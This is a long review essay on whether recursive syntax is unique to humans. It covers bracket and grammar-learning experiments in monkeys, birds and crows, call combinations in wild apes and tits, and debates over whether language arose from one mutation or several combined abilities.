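In 2004 Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser played strings of syllables to cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, and to university students. A woman spoke the A syllables and a man spoke the Bs. After a tamarin had listened to one pattern for a while, the experimenters played new strings and recorded whether it turned towards the loudspeaker. Tamarins used to (AB)ⁿ looked more often when they heard AⁿBⁿ, so they had noticed the change. Tamarins used to AⁿBⁿ reacted no differently to the two patterns. The students told the patterns apart about 85 percent of the time. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins can learn finite-state patterns but not more demanding ones like AⁿBⁿ.

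The students, however, may not have learned the demanding kind either. Psychologists in France repeated the task with 32 students and gave every A syllable a fixed B partner, so that the strings were truly centre-embedded. The students again scored about 83 percent on the pattern of voices, but their answers didn't depend on whether the partners came in the right order. They also did better with longer strings, although longer nested strings should be harder. They seem to have heard one switch of voice in AABB and several in ABAB. If people can pass without noticing any nesting, a tamarin's failure doesn't show that it can't nest. In UChicago Medicine's *Uniquely human component of language found in gregarious birds*, Howard Nusbaum, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, complained more generally that "there are many ways for an experiment to fail."

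Gentner, Fenn, Nusbaum and colleagues (2006) tested starlings, which learn long, complex songs. They built strings from two natural starling sounds, rattles (A) and warbles (B), and rewarded the birds for responding to one pattern and not the other. Nine of eleven birds learned the difference, after roughly 10,000 to 50,000 trials each. They then sorted new strings correctly and rejected ones that fitted neither pattern, such as ABBA. Some birds also handled strings with three or four of each sound. *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds* concluded that the ability to classify sequences from recursive, centre-embedded grammars "is not uniquely human".

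This was better evidence than the tamarins provided, since the birds succeeded and the controls ruled out several shortcuts. But no rattle was paired with a particular warble, so the starlings never faced the test in the last column. A Dutch team led by Caroline van Heijningen then trained eight zebra finches on the same two patterns. The birds learned them and still succeeded with new sounds of the same types. With sounds of unfamiliar types, seven of the eight failed, which suggests that they had learned something about how the strings sounded. The eighth bird generalised, but further tests showed that simpler rules could explain its choices too. Leiden University's *Songbird passes grammar test using mnemonics* (2009) said it was premature to claim that other species recognise complex grammatical rules, and added that humans also tend to use simple rules in this kind of task.

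In 2011 Kentaro Abe and Dai Watanabe reported that Bengalese finches called more when they heard strings that broke a centre-embedded pattern. In this pattern, each sound before the centre was paired with a particular sound after it. Critics replied that the correct test strings also sounded more like the ones the birds already knew, so the finches could have reacted to the overall resemblance rather than to the pattern.

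Birds may not store the order of the sounds they hear. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, favour a model in which each sound leaves a memory trace that fades within seconds or minutes, so the most recent sounds have the most influence. They apply it to zebra finches that had learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to strings such as BBA and AAB. To test whether the birds had learned that the rewarded strings begin and end with the same sound, the experimenters played them ABBA, which the birds mostly ignored. The fading-trace model predicts this, because the last three sounds of ABBA are BBA, which had never earned a reward. Lind and Jon-And also cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments that fits the model. An animal with this sort of memory could learn a good deal about sequences but would be poorly equipped to understand a sentence.

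### The bracket test

*Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues, 2020) describes a task that avoids most of these problems. The subject sees four brackets scattered on a touchscreen and must touch them in the right order. Each opening bracket matches one closing bracket in shape and colour, so every A has its own B. Subjects first learned two lists, { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The experimenters then showed them the two inner pairs together for the first time and accepted any order, so that the subjects' choices would show what they had learned from the training.

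Of the 24 ways to order four brackets, two are centre-embedded, ( [ ] ) and [ ( ) ], and two are crossed, ( [ ) ] and [ ( ] ). A subject that had learned only that opening brackets come before closing ones would produce both kinds equally often. One that relied on which bracket had followed which in training would tend to produce a third kind, such as ( ) [ ], which the researchers call tail-embedded.

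The human subjects were 10 American adults, 50 American children aged three to five, and 37 adults from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, many of whom have had little schooling. Three rhesus macaques did the same task and needed an average of 1,368 trials to learn each list, although they had practised ordering pictures before.

In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), Liao, Brecht and colleagues repeated the experiment with two hand-raised carrion crows. The percentages below are shares of the trials with the new combination. Guessing would give about 8 percent in either column.

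| Group | Centre-embedded | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 93% | at most 7% |
| Tsimane' adults | 63% | 22% |
| American children | 43% | 17% |
| Crows | 38% | 18% |
| Macaques, first test | 26% | 28% |
| Macaques, after two more lists | 25% | 10% |

At first the macaques behaved as though they had learned only positions. After training on two more lists, they produced far more centre-embedded than crossed orders. Ferrigno and colleagues take this to mean that the macaques had needed more examples than people do, but their share of centre-embedded orders had not risen. Crossed orders had become rarer, partly because one of the three animals, Coltrane, had switched to tail-embedded orders in 33 of 50 trials. The other two clearly preferred centre-embedded orders.

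The macaques then worked through 30 lists of brackets they had never seen. They could respond freely to each list five times before the experimenters began rewarding only centre-embedded orders. In the free trials they produced 135 centre-embedded orders and 109 crossed ones. Most of this narrow margin came from a monkey named Beyoncé, who nested the brackets in 34 of her 50 free trials. Ferrigno and colleagues present her as an existence proof that a monkey can do this. That inference is sound if no simpler method explains her success, but it does not show how common the ability is.

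The crows did better than the macaques on first exposure, and about as well as the children. Liao and colleagues then trained the crows on two lists of three pairs each and tested them on new mixtures of those pairs. Six of the 720 possible orders are centre-embedded, so a crow that guessed would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. The crows succeeded in 579 of 1,343 trials, or 43 percent, and hardly ever produced a crossed order.

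### Could the crows have learned links instead?

Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot replied that ordinary associative learning, in which an animal links things that occur together, could produce the crows' results. The argument, as Lind and Jon-And set it out, starts from the border around every closing bracket, a detail Liao's team had copied from the macaque study. In training, a bordered symbol never came first or second in the correct order, so a crow could learn to peck those symbols later.

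Suppose the crow sees a round pair and a square pair. It avoids the bordered symbols and pecks the two opening brackets first, say the round one and then the square one. In training, pecking the square opening bracket always led directly to the square closing bracket, so the crow pecks that one third. Only the round closing bracket is left, so the crow produces the nested sequence ( [ ] ) without ever relating the first symbol to the last.

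In Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*, Liao responds that if the borders had taught the birds only to peck opening brackets first, crossed orders would have been as common as nested ones. That is correct, but Rey and Fagot's explanation also includes the link from each inner opening bracket to its partner, which is enough to favour nesting. The two-pair experiment therefore can't distinguish their explanation from recursion.

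The three-pair experiment is more informative. Some of its new lists only swapped pairs that had held the same position, such as the two innermost ones. The crows nested 65 percent of these lists, but Liao and colleagues concede that they could do this just by remembering positions. Other lists combined two pairs that had held the same position, so the remembered positions conflicted. The crows nested 31 percent of these, which suggests that remembering positions probably helped them with the first kind. But 31 percent is still about 37 times the chance rate.

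The design allowed twelve lists of this conflicting kind, and eight of them included at least one pair that had been innermost in the three-pair training. In those eight, a crow could still use a learned link to close the middle of the sequence. The other four lists contained no such pair, so in the three-pair training none of their opening brackets had been followed directly by its partner. Liao and colleagues emphasise lists of this kind, and success on them is the hardest for Rey and Fagot to explain. But each of the four included a pair that had been innermost in the crows' earlier two-pair training, so a crow could have remembered that link. It could also have matched brackets by shape and colour while using other fragments of the trained order. Two birds and four lists provide little evidence to settle the question.

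Liao and colleagues chose not to test whether either bird could nest more deeply than in its training, because even children struggle to extend a pattern to new depths. The decision is understandable, but it leaves out the ability that makes recursion interesting. Macaques have come closer to showing that ability. In 2018 Xinjian Jiang and colleagues taught two of them to watch a sequence of locations on a screen and repeat it in reverse order, and the monkeys then did so for longer sequences than those in training. Reversal has the same abstract pattern as centre-embedding and requires something like a stack. The monkeys needed thousands of trials, whereas preschool children learned quickly, but their performance is the best evidence so far that a monkey's memory can work this way without a fixed limit of two pairs. However, the task involved only locations, with no phrases to combine.

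In *Centre-embedded structures are a by-product of associative learning and working memory constraints*, Rey, Perruchet and Fagot trained baboons to match pairs of shapes. When a baboon then saw the first members of two pairs, it tended to choose the partner of the second and then the partner of the first. This produced the nested order A₁A₂B₂B₁ without any training in nesting. They propose that human centre-embedding may partly or even entirely come from the same associative process. *What baboons can (not) tell us about natural language grammars* (2016) rejects this extension to humans, because the baboons had learned which response went with which shape and responded to the most recent shape first. Doing so can imitate the order of a nested sentence without relating its parts.

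People don't seem to find nesting especially natural either, at least when the sequence has no meaning. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, taught adults both centre-embedded and crossed patterns, then tested them on sequences longer than those in training. The adults learned both but found the crossed pattern easier, which would be surprising if people used a memory built for nesting on every sequence. Bracket tasks may therefore be rather weak evidence about syntax in any species, because even humans may solve them with general memory.

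### Calls that combine in the wild

Animals may do better with their own signals than with brackets. Zebra finches build notes into syllables, syllables into motifs, and motifs into longer bouts of song. This is hierarchical but not recursive, because a motif does not contain another motif. *Labels, cognomes, and cyclic computation* points out that the groups in finch song also lack labels. In a human sentence, "the old grey cat" has the label "noun phrase" and can go wherever any noun phrase can go.

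Birdsong also seems to lack the kind of meaning that would make syntax useful. *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* reports that the songs of many birds and whales, and the call sequences of some primates, follow rules about which sounds may come next. Most bird species in playback experiments recognise a song that breaks these rules, but there is little evidence that the order of the parts changes what a song means. Human languages also have rules about the order of sounds, separate from their rules for sentences. English speakers accept "blick" as a possible word and reject "bnick" because of these sound rules.

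A few animals do combine calls that have separate meanings. Such a combination is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The best-known case, which Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2016, is the Japanese tit, a small songbird. Tits that hear its ABC call look around for danger, and those that hear its D call approach the caller. When the researchers played the natural combination, ABC followed by D, the birds did both. When they reversed the order, the birds rarely did either.

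The reversed calls might have failed because they sounded odd. So in 2017 Suzuki's team replaced the D call with the corresponding call of the willow tit, which Japanese tits often flock with. The birds had probably never heard the two species' calls combined in a single sequence, but they responded appropriately when ABC came first, and less so when the order was reversed. They seem to have been applying an ordering rule, not just recognising a familiar sound.

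Even so, the tits' combination may have a very simple kind of meaning. Linguists call a combination AB trivially compositional if it applies exactly when both A and B do. A bearded cook, for example, is someone who has a beard and is a cook. "Terrible cook" is nontrivially compositional because "terrible" modifies "cook". A terrible cook is bad at cooking but may be a decent person in every other way. The combination of "look around" and "come here" can be trivial even if the birds require a particular order.

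In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported nontrivial call combinations in wild bonobos. They made 700 recordings in the Democratic Republic of Congo and noted more than 300 features of the situation around each call, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They borrowed a method from computational linguistics that infers a word's meaning from the contexts it appears in. The method placed calls from similar situations close together on a kind of map, and the team checked whether each combination's position was related to the positions of its parts. Four combinations met their criteria for compositionality, three of them nontrivial. One of these joins a peep, which they translate roughly as "I would like to", with a whistle, roughly "let's stay together". Bonobos use it in tense social situations.

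The method has the advantage of considering the whole repertoire rather than one striking example. But it measures what tends to happen around a call, using features that a human observer chose to record. No one played the combinations back to other bonobos to see whether they understood them. The distinction between trivial and nontrivial meaning also depends on the researchers' statistical criteria, so the three cases need experimental confirmation.

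Chimpanzees show a similar range. In 2025, Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues analysed 4,323 utterances from 53 wild chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire and compared 16 two-call combinations with their component calls. Some combinations added meanings together. For example, chimpanzees could combine a feeding call with a resting call when they were doing both. Other combinations narrowed an ambiguous call to one of its uses. Still others, like idioms, had a meaning that neither part would predict. Chimpanzees combined calls connected with resting and with friendly contact, for instance, while making a nest. This study was also observational, but a 2023 playback experiment by Maël Leroux and colleagues tested how listeners respond. Chimpanzees that meet a snake often combine an alarm call with a call that recruits others. Those that heard an artificial version of this combination looked towards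 the loudspeaker for longer than those that heard either call alone.

These discoveries narrow the gap between animal calls and language, but pairing calls is not a partial form of unbounded syntax. Twelve types of call allow at most 144 ordered pairs, and an animal could learn the meaning of each pair separately. Longer sequences would increase the total, but it would remain finite under any fixed maximum length. Merge has no maximum because one combination can become part of another. To show this in chimpanzees, researchers would need to find that a pair AB behaves as a single unit next to a third call. The clearest evidence would be a sequence ABC that listeners interpret in two ways, as English speakers do with "unlockable", but no study of wild apes or birds has found one.

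Orangutan calls are the main candidate for nesting in a natural signal. Adriano Lameira and colleagues reported in 2024 that the long calls of wild males contain sounds repeated at a regular beat, grouped into larger units that also repeat at a regular beat. In 2025 the team described three such layers in the alarm calls of Sumatran females. Nesting one regular beat inside another satisfies a loose definition of recursion, but two bodily rhythms running at different speeds can produce the same pattern without a rule that takes its own output as input. The layers also have no known separate meanings.

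### The claim that only recursion is unique

Much of this research responds to a 2002 paper by Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch, who distinguished a broad language faculty from a narrow one. The broad faculty includes everything people need for language, such as memory, hearing, vocal control and a stock of concepts, most of which other animals share in some form. The narrow faculty is whatever part of this is unique to humans and to language. They hypothesized that it contains only recursion and the means of connecting recursive structures to thought and speech.

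They also suggested that recursion might have evolved for some other purpose, such as navigation, number or keeping track of social relationships. If so, an animal could have recursion and never use it to communicate. A crow pecking at brackets is therefore relevant to the hypothesis even though wild crows do not produce sentences, and the absence of recursion from an animal's natural calls can't prove that the animal lacks it.

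Steven Pinker and Ray Jackendoff objected in 2005 that the narrow faculty must contain much more than recursion. For instance, no other animal acquires tens of thousands of words, and human grammars have devices other than recursion, such as case and agreement. They also argued that recursion is not special to language, since people can see a pattern made of smaller patterns. On their view, a species could gain recursion and still be a long way from talking. These objections seriously challenge the 2002 hypothesis that the narrow faculty contains only recursion, but they aren't evidence that another animal has recursive syntax.

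Daniel Everett raised a different difficulty in the same year. He reported that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no embedded clauses. Other linguists dispute his analysis. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that even if he is right, they were describing a capacity that people need not use in every language, and that Pirahã speakers can learn Portuguese, which has embedded clauses. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to refute. If people can have the capacity for recursion without using it in their language, then the absence of embedding in animal calls is not strong evidence that animals lack the capacity.

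A more radical objection is that no such faculty exists. *The language faculty that wasn't* argues that people learn recursive constructions one at a time, through experience, and process them using skills for handling sequences, which did not evolve for language. As evidence, it cites the fact that people get lost at three levels of centre-embedding, which a speaker with an unlimited rule ought to manage. Chomsky's side answers that people get lost because their memory is limited, not because they lack the rule, just as someone who knows how to multiply will make mistakes with twenty-digit numbers.

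The failures with centre-embedding don't settle which of these views is right, but other sentences help a little. People easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that stole the fish that fell off the table", because each clause is finished before the next begins, leaving little to hold in memory. In sentences like this, people do embed four or five levels deep, with new content each time. Whatever the mechanism, human speech shows much more recursion than centre-embedding suggests. Researchers testing animals have concentrated on centre-embedding because its order is easy to score. As a result, they compare species on the construction that humans handle worst, where a crow or a macaque has the best chance of matching them.

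### How large is the remaining gap?

Recursive syntax is no longer clearly unique to humans if it is defined broadly. Macaques and crows have it if it means producing sequences in a nested order after training. If it means combining two meaningful signals to convey a third meaning, Japanese tits and chimpanzees very probably have it, and bonobos may even use one call to modify another. Under either definition, the trait probably evolved separately in birds and apes, because so many of the species between them on the evolutionary tree show no sign of these abilities. It is less clear how many times it evolved among apes, since chimpanzees, bonobos and humans may have inherited a simple form of call combination from their common ancestor.

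A more detailed description of recursive syntax is a system in which a combination of meaningful parts can itself become a part of a larger combination, under the same rule and to no fixed depth. Only humans are known to have such a system. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Chomsky was not convinced that either the monkeys or the crows understood recursion, and he has a good case under this description because the brackets they used had no meaning. In practice, reusing phrases means there is no limit to how long a sentence a child can build from a dozen words, whereas a chimpanzee with a dozen calls can say only a limited number of things.

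The evidence for a single origin is still weaker than the claim's fame suggests. Researchers have analysed the call combinations of only a few species in enough detail to look for meaning, and the main laboratory results rest on three macaques and two crows. Finding a bird or ape that understood three-part combinations according to how the parts are grouped would close much of the remaining gap with humans. So far, humans are the only known case among the small share of animal species that researchers have studied closely.

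## Is language one innovation or a combination of several?

Language may be unique to humans because it depended on a single change so improbable that it happened only once. Or it may have required several abilities, each fairly common among animals, that only one lineage ever had together. In the first case, our ancestors would not have developed language in most replays of evolution that began just before the change. In the second, chance affected which abilities came together in one lineage, but the last of them may have been quite likely to evolve once the others were present.

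### The case for a sudden origin

Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick defend the view that language arose suddenly in their 2016 book *Why Only Us*. They argue that the core of language is Merge, an operation that joins two units into a set and can then apply to its own output. They propose that a single mutation slightly rewired the brain of one person in Africa, who passed Merge on to everyone alive today. They think Merge was useful for thinking first and for talking only later, because a mutation that only helped people talk would have done little for the one person who had it.

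One of their main reasons is the archaeological record. Bolhuis and colleagues, who include both men, date the first anatomically recognisable *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago. The earliest objects they accept as symbolic are pierced shell beads from around 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques, about 80,000 years old, from South Africa's Blombos Cave. They exclude stone tools because people can learn to make them purely by imitation. If language triggered the new behaviour, it arrived late, leaving little time for a long series of genetic changes. They add that any child can learn any language, whatever the child's ancestry, so the capacity has apparently not changed since.

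Beads, however, are poor evidence of when language began. They suggest that people had symbols by a certain date, but people can talk for a very long time without making anything that survives. The appearance of modern behaviour also looks less sudden than it once did. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, note that signs of it turn up at scattered times and places, and that archaeologists now credit other human species with some of the artefacts. Boeckx (2023), in *What made us “hunter-gatherers of words”*, argues that our lineage is at least twice as old as the traditional 200,000 years, which leaves much more time for gradual change.

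Berwick and Chomsky also make an argument that doesn't depend on dates. Recursion requires an animal to combine two units and then combine the result with something else. There seems to be no intermediate stage between being unable to reuse the result and always being able to, and they conclude that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield." They argue that if Merge can't exist in part, it must have appeared all at once.

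### Does an all-or-nothing ability need a single mutation?

Martins and Boeckx call this inference the "no half-Merge fallacy". They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries it out. Merge describes what the system computes. A brain might need many genes and many changes to its wiring to perform even a very simple operation. It is just as hard to picture half of counting or half of walking on two legs, but nobody concludes that a single mutation produced either. Martins and Boeckx know of no case in which a single mutation gave rise to a new behaviour.

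Martins and Boeckx also suggest how Merge itself could have evolved in two steps. Linguists distinguish external Merge, which joins two separate items, as in {the, apples}, from internal Merge, which reuses part of an existing phrase, such as the "what" in "guess what boys eat". Martins and Boeckx associate external Merge with nested patterns and internal Merge with crossed ones, which they think require more memory. In that case, external Merge could have evolved thousands of years before internal Merge.

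Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, replied that the two-step account wrongly has two restricted operations evolve before the simpler, unrestricted one. Plain Merge forms a set from any two things. External Merge adds the condition that the two things be separate, and internal Merge adds the condition that one be part of the other. Berwick and Chomsky also deny that internal Merge goes with crossed patterns, because "where are you going" uses it and has a nested structure. The ranking of patterns by the memory they require applies to strings of symbols in a fixed order, but the sets Merge forms are unordered.

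The reply answers that two-step story well, provided that Merge is the right description of syntax. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* disputes that description. It argues that joining items in pairs, reusing the result and moving items within a phrase are separate properties, and that syntax looks indivisible only because linguists have grouped them under one term. On this view, an ancestor that could join words in pairs but never reuse the pairs would have had part of human syntax.

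More importantly, Berwick and Chomsky agree that it would be a fallacy to infer the number of evolutionary steps from an operation's formal simplicity, and they accept that many steps came before Merge. The no half-Merge argument therefore can't show that Merge arose through a single mutation, because an all-or-nothing operation can still depend on many earlier changes. Evolution can't work towards a future goal, so each of those changes must have been useful for something else, or at least harmless enough to persist. Proponents of a gradual account have to identify those earlier uses, while proponents of a sudden one have to explain how one mutation could do so much.

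### How likely is one very large mutation?

For a mutation to become universal, it has to occur and then reach fixation, meaning that everyone carries it. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear by chance while only a few individuals have them. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) compared the sudden and gradual accounts by estimating the probability of each step. They granted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions: a breeding population of at most about 15,000, a window of roughly 100,000 years, and a mutation that has its full effect even if inherited from only one parent. They also assumed that the mutation's benefit doesn't depend on how many other people have it, as one would expect if Merge first helped with private thought.

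Let *s* be the mutation's advantage, so that carriers leave on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else. The largest advantage they considered was *s* = 1, which means twice as many. In a population of size *N*, a mutation that starts in one person reaches fixation with probability

P(fixation) = (1 − e^(−2s/(2+s))) / (1 − e^(−4Ns/(2+s)))

When *N* is in the thousands and the advantage is not tiny, the denominator is nearly 1. The formula then gives a chance of about 49 percent for *s* = 1, but only 3 percent for *s* = 1/30. A Merge mutation with a huge advantage would therefore have had a good chance of spreading.

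A mutation with a large advantage is far less likely to occur in the first place than one with a small advantage. De Boer and colleagues used a theoretical result that, in organisms that are already well adapted, beneficial mutations become exponentially rarer as their advantage increases. They set the average advantage of a new beneficial mutation at 1/30, so the share with an advantage of at least *s* is e^(−30s). About 5 percent have an advantage of 0.1 or more, and about 1 in 10 trillion have an advantage of 1 or more.

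De Boer and colleagues give no overall probability for the sudden scenario, but a rough calculation suggests it is very low. A population of 15,000 with a new generation every 25 years would have about 60 million births in 100,000 years. Even if every child had carried a new beneficial mutation, which is far too generous an assumption, the chance that at least one of these mutations had an advantage of 1 or more would be about 1 in 180,000. Such a mutation would be about 15 times more likely to spread than an average one, but that is far too little to offset its rarity.

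The researchers then simulated how mutations that had occurred and spread in a population of 1,500 would add up to a total advantage of 1. A single mutation almost never produced the whole advantage. Nearly every run included at least one fairly large step, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4, and the model's settings imply about fifteen steps on average. Evolution in this model is gradual, but it happens through a modest number of important changes rather than thousands of tiny ones.

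The result depends heavily on the figure of 1/30, which comes from a small set of virus mutations because nobody has comparable data for humans. The virus data suggested averages between 1/53 and 1/37, and the researchers chose a higher value to avoid being unfair to large mutations. But if human mutations of this kind had an average advantage of 1/5, about 0.7 percent of them would reach an advantage of 1, and the sudden account would look much more plausible.

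The model also measures a mutation's effect on reproductive success rather than on grammar. A mutation that completed Merge but gave its first carriers a reproductive advantage of only 0.1 would not be especially unusual. So the model is a strong argument against one mutation with an enormous benefit, but a weaker one against Merge appearing in one step. A defender of the sudden view could accept a smaller benefit, though a mutation with an advantage of 0.1 has only about a 9 percent chance of spreading.

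Gradual accounts also have a difficulty. If language evolved for communication, an early mutation would have been of little use until other people had it too, which makes fixation dramatically less likely in the model. De Boer and colleagues answer that mutations with small effects recur, so if one disappears, another like it can eventually take its place. A history made of repeatable steps is less contingent because it depends less on any one lucky event. But the model only compares the two routes to language and doesn't estimate how often a lineage of apes would take either one.

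### A rare step made of ordinary mutations

A single ability could be the bottleneck even if the mutations behind it were unremarkable. In *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language*, Jon-And, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) suggest that this ability is an accurate memory for the order of events. They think other animals lack it because it usually does more harm than good.

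Remembering order can do harm because it gives an animal more to learn. An animal that can tell *n* things apart and responds only to the latest one has to learn *n* responses. If it uses the last two, it may have to learn *n*², so 500 things become 250,000 ordered pairs. In a simulation with 500 stimuli, learners that used only the latest one responded well to about 75 percent of sequences after around 5,000 trials. Learners that used the last two needed more than 80,000 trials to do as well. Remembering order is useful overall only for an animal that has very many opportunities to learn, encounters sequences worth learning, and can ignore the irrelevant ones. Jon-And and colleagues think early humans probably met the first two conditions.

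On this account, language depended on lucky circumstances that made a demanding ability worthwhile. The weak point is the premise that no other animal represents order accurately. The macaques that learned to repeat sequences of locations backwards are some evidence against it, although they needed thousands of trials. Songbirds also copy long sequences, but Jon-And and colleagues attribute this to a specialised memory for song.

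### Parts with separate histories

Arnon and colleagues reject explanations based on any single factor, whether a mutation or a mental ability. They treat language as several capacities that evolved at different times and under different pressures, then came together in humans. They discuss vocal production learning, linguistic structure and the social motivation to communicate, but don't intend these as a complete list. They think a timescale of hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps millions, is more plausible than the 50,000 to 150,000 years of older accounts.

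Vocal learning is a clear example of a component of language that recurs in other species. Humans share it with songbirds, bats, whales, seals and elephants, among others. Janik and Knörnschild (2021), in *Vocal production learning in mammals revisited*, report that some of these mammals copy artificial sounds or human speech. *Birds, primates, and spoken language origins* mentions a harbour seal and a dolphin that imitated human sounds, an African elephant that imitated the calls of Asian elephants, and another elephant that imitated the sound of passing trucks. *Vocal learning in animals and humans* reports clear evidence of the ability in the Australian musk duck. No other member of the duck and goose order is known to have it, so the musk duck probably evolved it separately.

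Other apes are much more limited than humans in vocal learning, which suggests that our ancestors developed the ability after their split from the chimpanzee line. Vocal learning is only one part of language, but it seems to have parts of its own. Young songbirds practise without prompting, much as babies babble, and some bats do something similar. When researchers blocked dopamine receptors in one region of young zebra finches' brains, the birds copied songs less well. A vocal learner may therefore need both a brain that can match sounds and a reward system that makes practice enjoyable.

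At least one gene that speech depends on, *FOXP2*, is much older than speech. In 2001, researchers found that a change to one letter of its DNA caused a speech disorder in half the members of a large family, who had trouble coordinating their mouth movements when they spoke. Others have since found different damaging changes to the gene in at least 28 people from 17 more families. But fish, frogs, reptiles, birds and other mammals also have versions of *FOXP2*, which are active in similar parts of the brain. Mice with the family's mutation have trouble learning new movements, so the gene seems to have helped animals learn movements long before any of them could speak.

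The human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee version at two places. When researchers put the human changes into mice, one study found no effect on the calls of adult males, while a later one found higher-pitched calls and more complex syllables. Neither study produced anything like speech, and Arnon and colleagues stress that no single genetic change is enough to produce a vocal learner. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that the three groups of vocal-learning birds share no more matching protein changes than other combinations of bird species do, although *FOXP2* helps control some of the genes with such changes.

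Linguistic structure is harder to find elsewhere. Deaf children without access to a sign language often invent their own gestures, known as homesign. In the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua, these children have put their gestures in a consistent order, such as "grape" before "eat". No one had shown them a language with this order, so it probably reflects a bias that humans bring to communication. A stable vocabulary and much of a full grammar develop only when people use a system together and pass it on.

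The motivation to communicate may be rarer still. People tell one another what they have seen and felt for no reward beyond being heard. Apes taught some signs by humans use them mostly to ask for things. Arnon and colleagues describe the human urge to share as unparalleled, and suggest that it evolved as our ancestors became less aggressive, as domesticated animals have. The Bengalese finch, a domesticated form of the white-rumped munia, is calmer than its wild relative and sings more complex songs. The comparison is suggestive, but a 2023 review by Erin Hecht and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a common domestication syndrome in animals' brains.

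The claim that language combines common parts is therefore well supported only for vocal learning, which may not be essential to language. Bolhuis and colleagues object that research on vocal learning explains speech rather than language, since sign languages work without sound. If the other two parts, recursive combination and the desire to share meanings, are close to unique, one of them may be the improbable step, and the combination matters less. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* (Fitch, 2012) suggests that rival theories often look incompatible because they address different components. Recursive combination could have originated suddenly even if vocal learning and the desire to share meanings evolved gradually over a long time.

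### What ancient DNA shows about Neanderthals

If the parts of language accumulated slowly, close relatives of *Homo sapiens* may have had some of them. Geneticists have recovered good-quality genomes from Neanderthals and Denisovans, whose ancestors split from ours about 600,000 years ago. Neanderthals had both of the human changes to the *FOXP2* protein, so these changes probably arose before the split, which would rule them out as the recent mutation required if language appeared suddenly. Having these changes doesn't show that Neanderthals could talk, since speech depends on many other genes.

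Bolhuis and colleagues emphasise how similar Neanderthal and modern human genomes are. They cite only about 100 differences in genes that code for proteins, most of them connected with functions such as smell and immunity, and think this fits a small, late change. But genes can also differ in when and where they are active. Researchers can infer some of this from traces that chemical marks leave in ancient DNA, and several differences specific to modern humans involve genes that affect the face and voice. These differences may have changed the sounds our ancestors could make, but they are not evidence about grammar.

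Interbreeding with Neanderthals provides another clue. Many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA, but a few regions of the modern genome have almost none, including the one that contains *FOXP2*. Natural selection may have removed Neanderthal variants there, but it is unclear which ones it acted against. Boeckx points out that studies have linked genes in these regions, including *FOXP2*, to traits such as risk-taking and impulsiveness.

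Fossils have the same limits. The hyoid, a small bone that supports the tongue, looks much the same in a Neanderthal from Kebara in Israel as in modern humans. This is consistent with speech, but an animal can have the anatomy for speech without language. Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson nevertheless argued in 2013 that recognisably modern language is older than the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans. Boeckx, who co-wrote both critiques of the sudden view, thinks they have gone too far the other way. In his view, scholars once took ornaments as proof that only *Homo sapiens* had modern minds, and now take similar objects as proof that Neanderthals had them too, without explaining any better why an ornament requires grammar.

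Arnon and colleagues think Neanderthals may already have been good vocal learners but probably lacked fully modern language. This is a reasonable guess, but the DNA evidence doesn't establish it. If Neanderthals and modern humans inherited a simpler language from their common ancestor, language would still have one origin, but an older one. There would be a second origin only if Neanderthals developed a language separately.

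### How unlikely is a combination?

A combination of common parts can be extremely rare. Suppose that language needs five parts, and that each evolves in 1 of every 20 lineages. These figures are invented purely for illustration. If the parts arise independently, the chance that a lineage has all five is

(1/20)⁵ = 1/3,200,000

No part is remarkable here, and no mutation is a freak, but most worlds with a million lineages would have no speakers.

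The assumption of independence does most of the work. Suppose instead that 1 lineage in 100 has some background condition that favours all five parts, such as a long childhood in a cooperative group, and that each part then has a 1 in 2 chance of evolving. In the other 99 lineages, each part has a 1 in 22 chance. Each part still occurs in exactly 1 of every 20 lineages overall, but the chance of all five is now

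(1/100) × (1/2)⁵ + (99/100) × (1/22)⁵ ≈ 1/3,200

The combination has become a thousand times more likely, although no single part has become more common. Parts can also make each other less likely, for example if they compete for the same limited energy. If having some of the parts halves the chance of each further part from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40, the combination becomes 16 times rarer than if the parts were independent.

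| Invented assumption | Chance of all five parts | Expected cases in 10,000 lineages |
|---|---|---|
| The parts are independent | 1 in 3.2 million | 0.003 |
| A shared condition favours all five | about 1 in 3,200 | about 3 |
| Each part makes the next less likely | 1 in 51.2 million | 0.0002 |

There are good reasons to doubt that the real parts of language are independent. Fitch lists vocal imitation, the drive to share meanings and recursive syntax among the abilities that changed substantially in the human line during the past 6 million years. It would be a striking coincidence if these changes were unrelated. Similarly, according to *How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand*, the linguist Derek Bickerton thought it highly unlikely that two traits as unusual as language and people's willingness to help non-relatives would develop independently in one species. Arnon and colleagues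 describe one way such traits could be linked, in which richer communication rewards better learners, who can in turn sustain richer communication.

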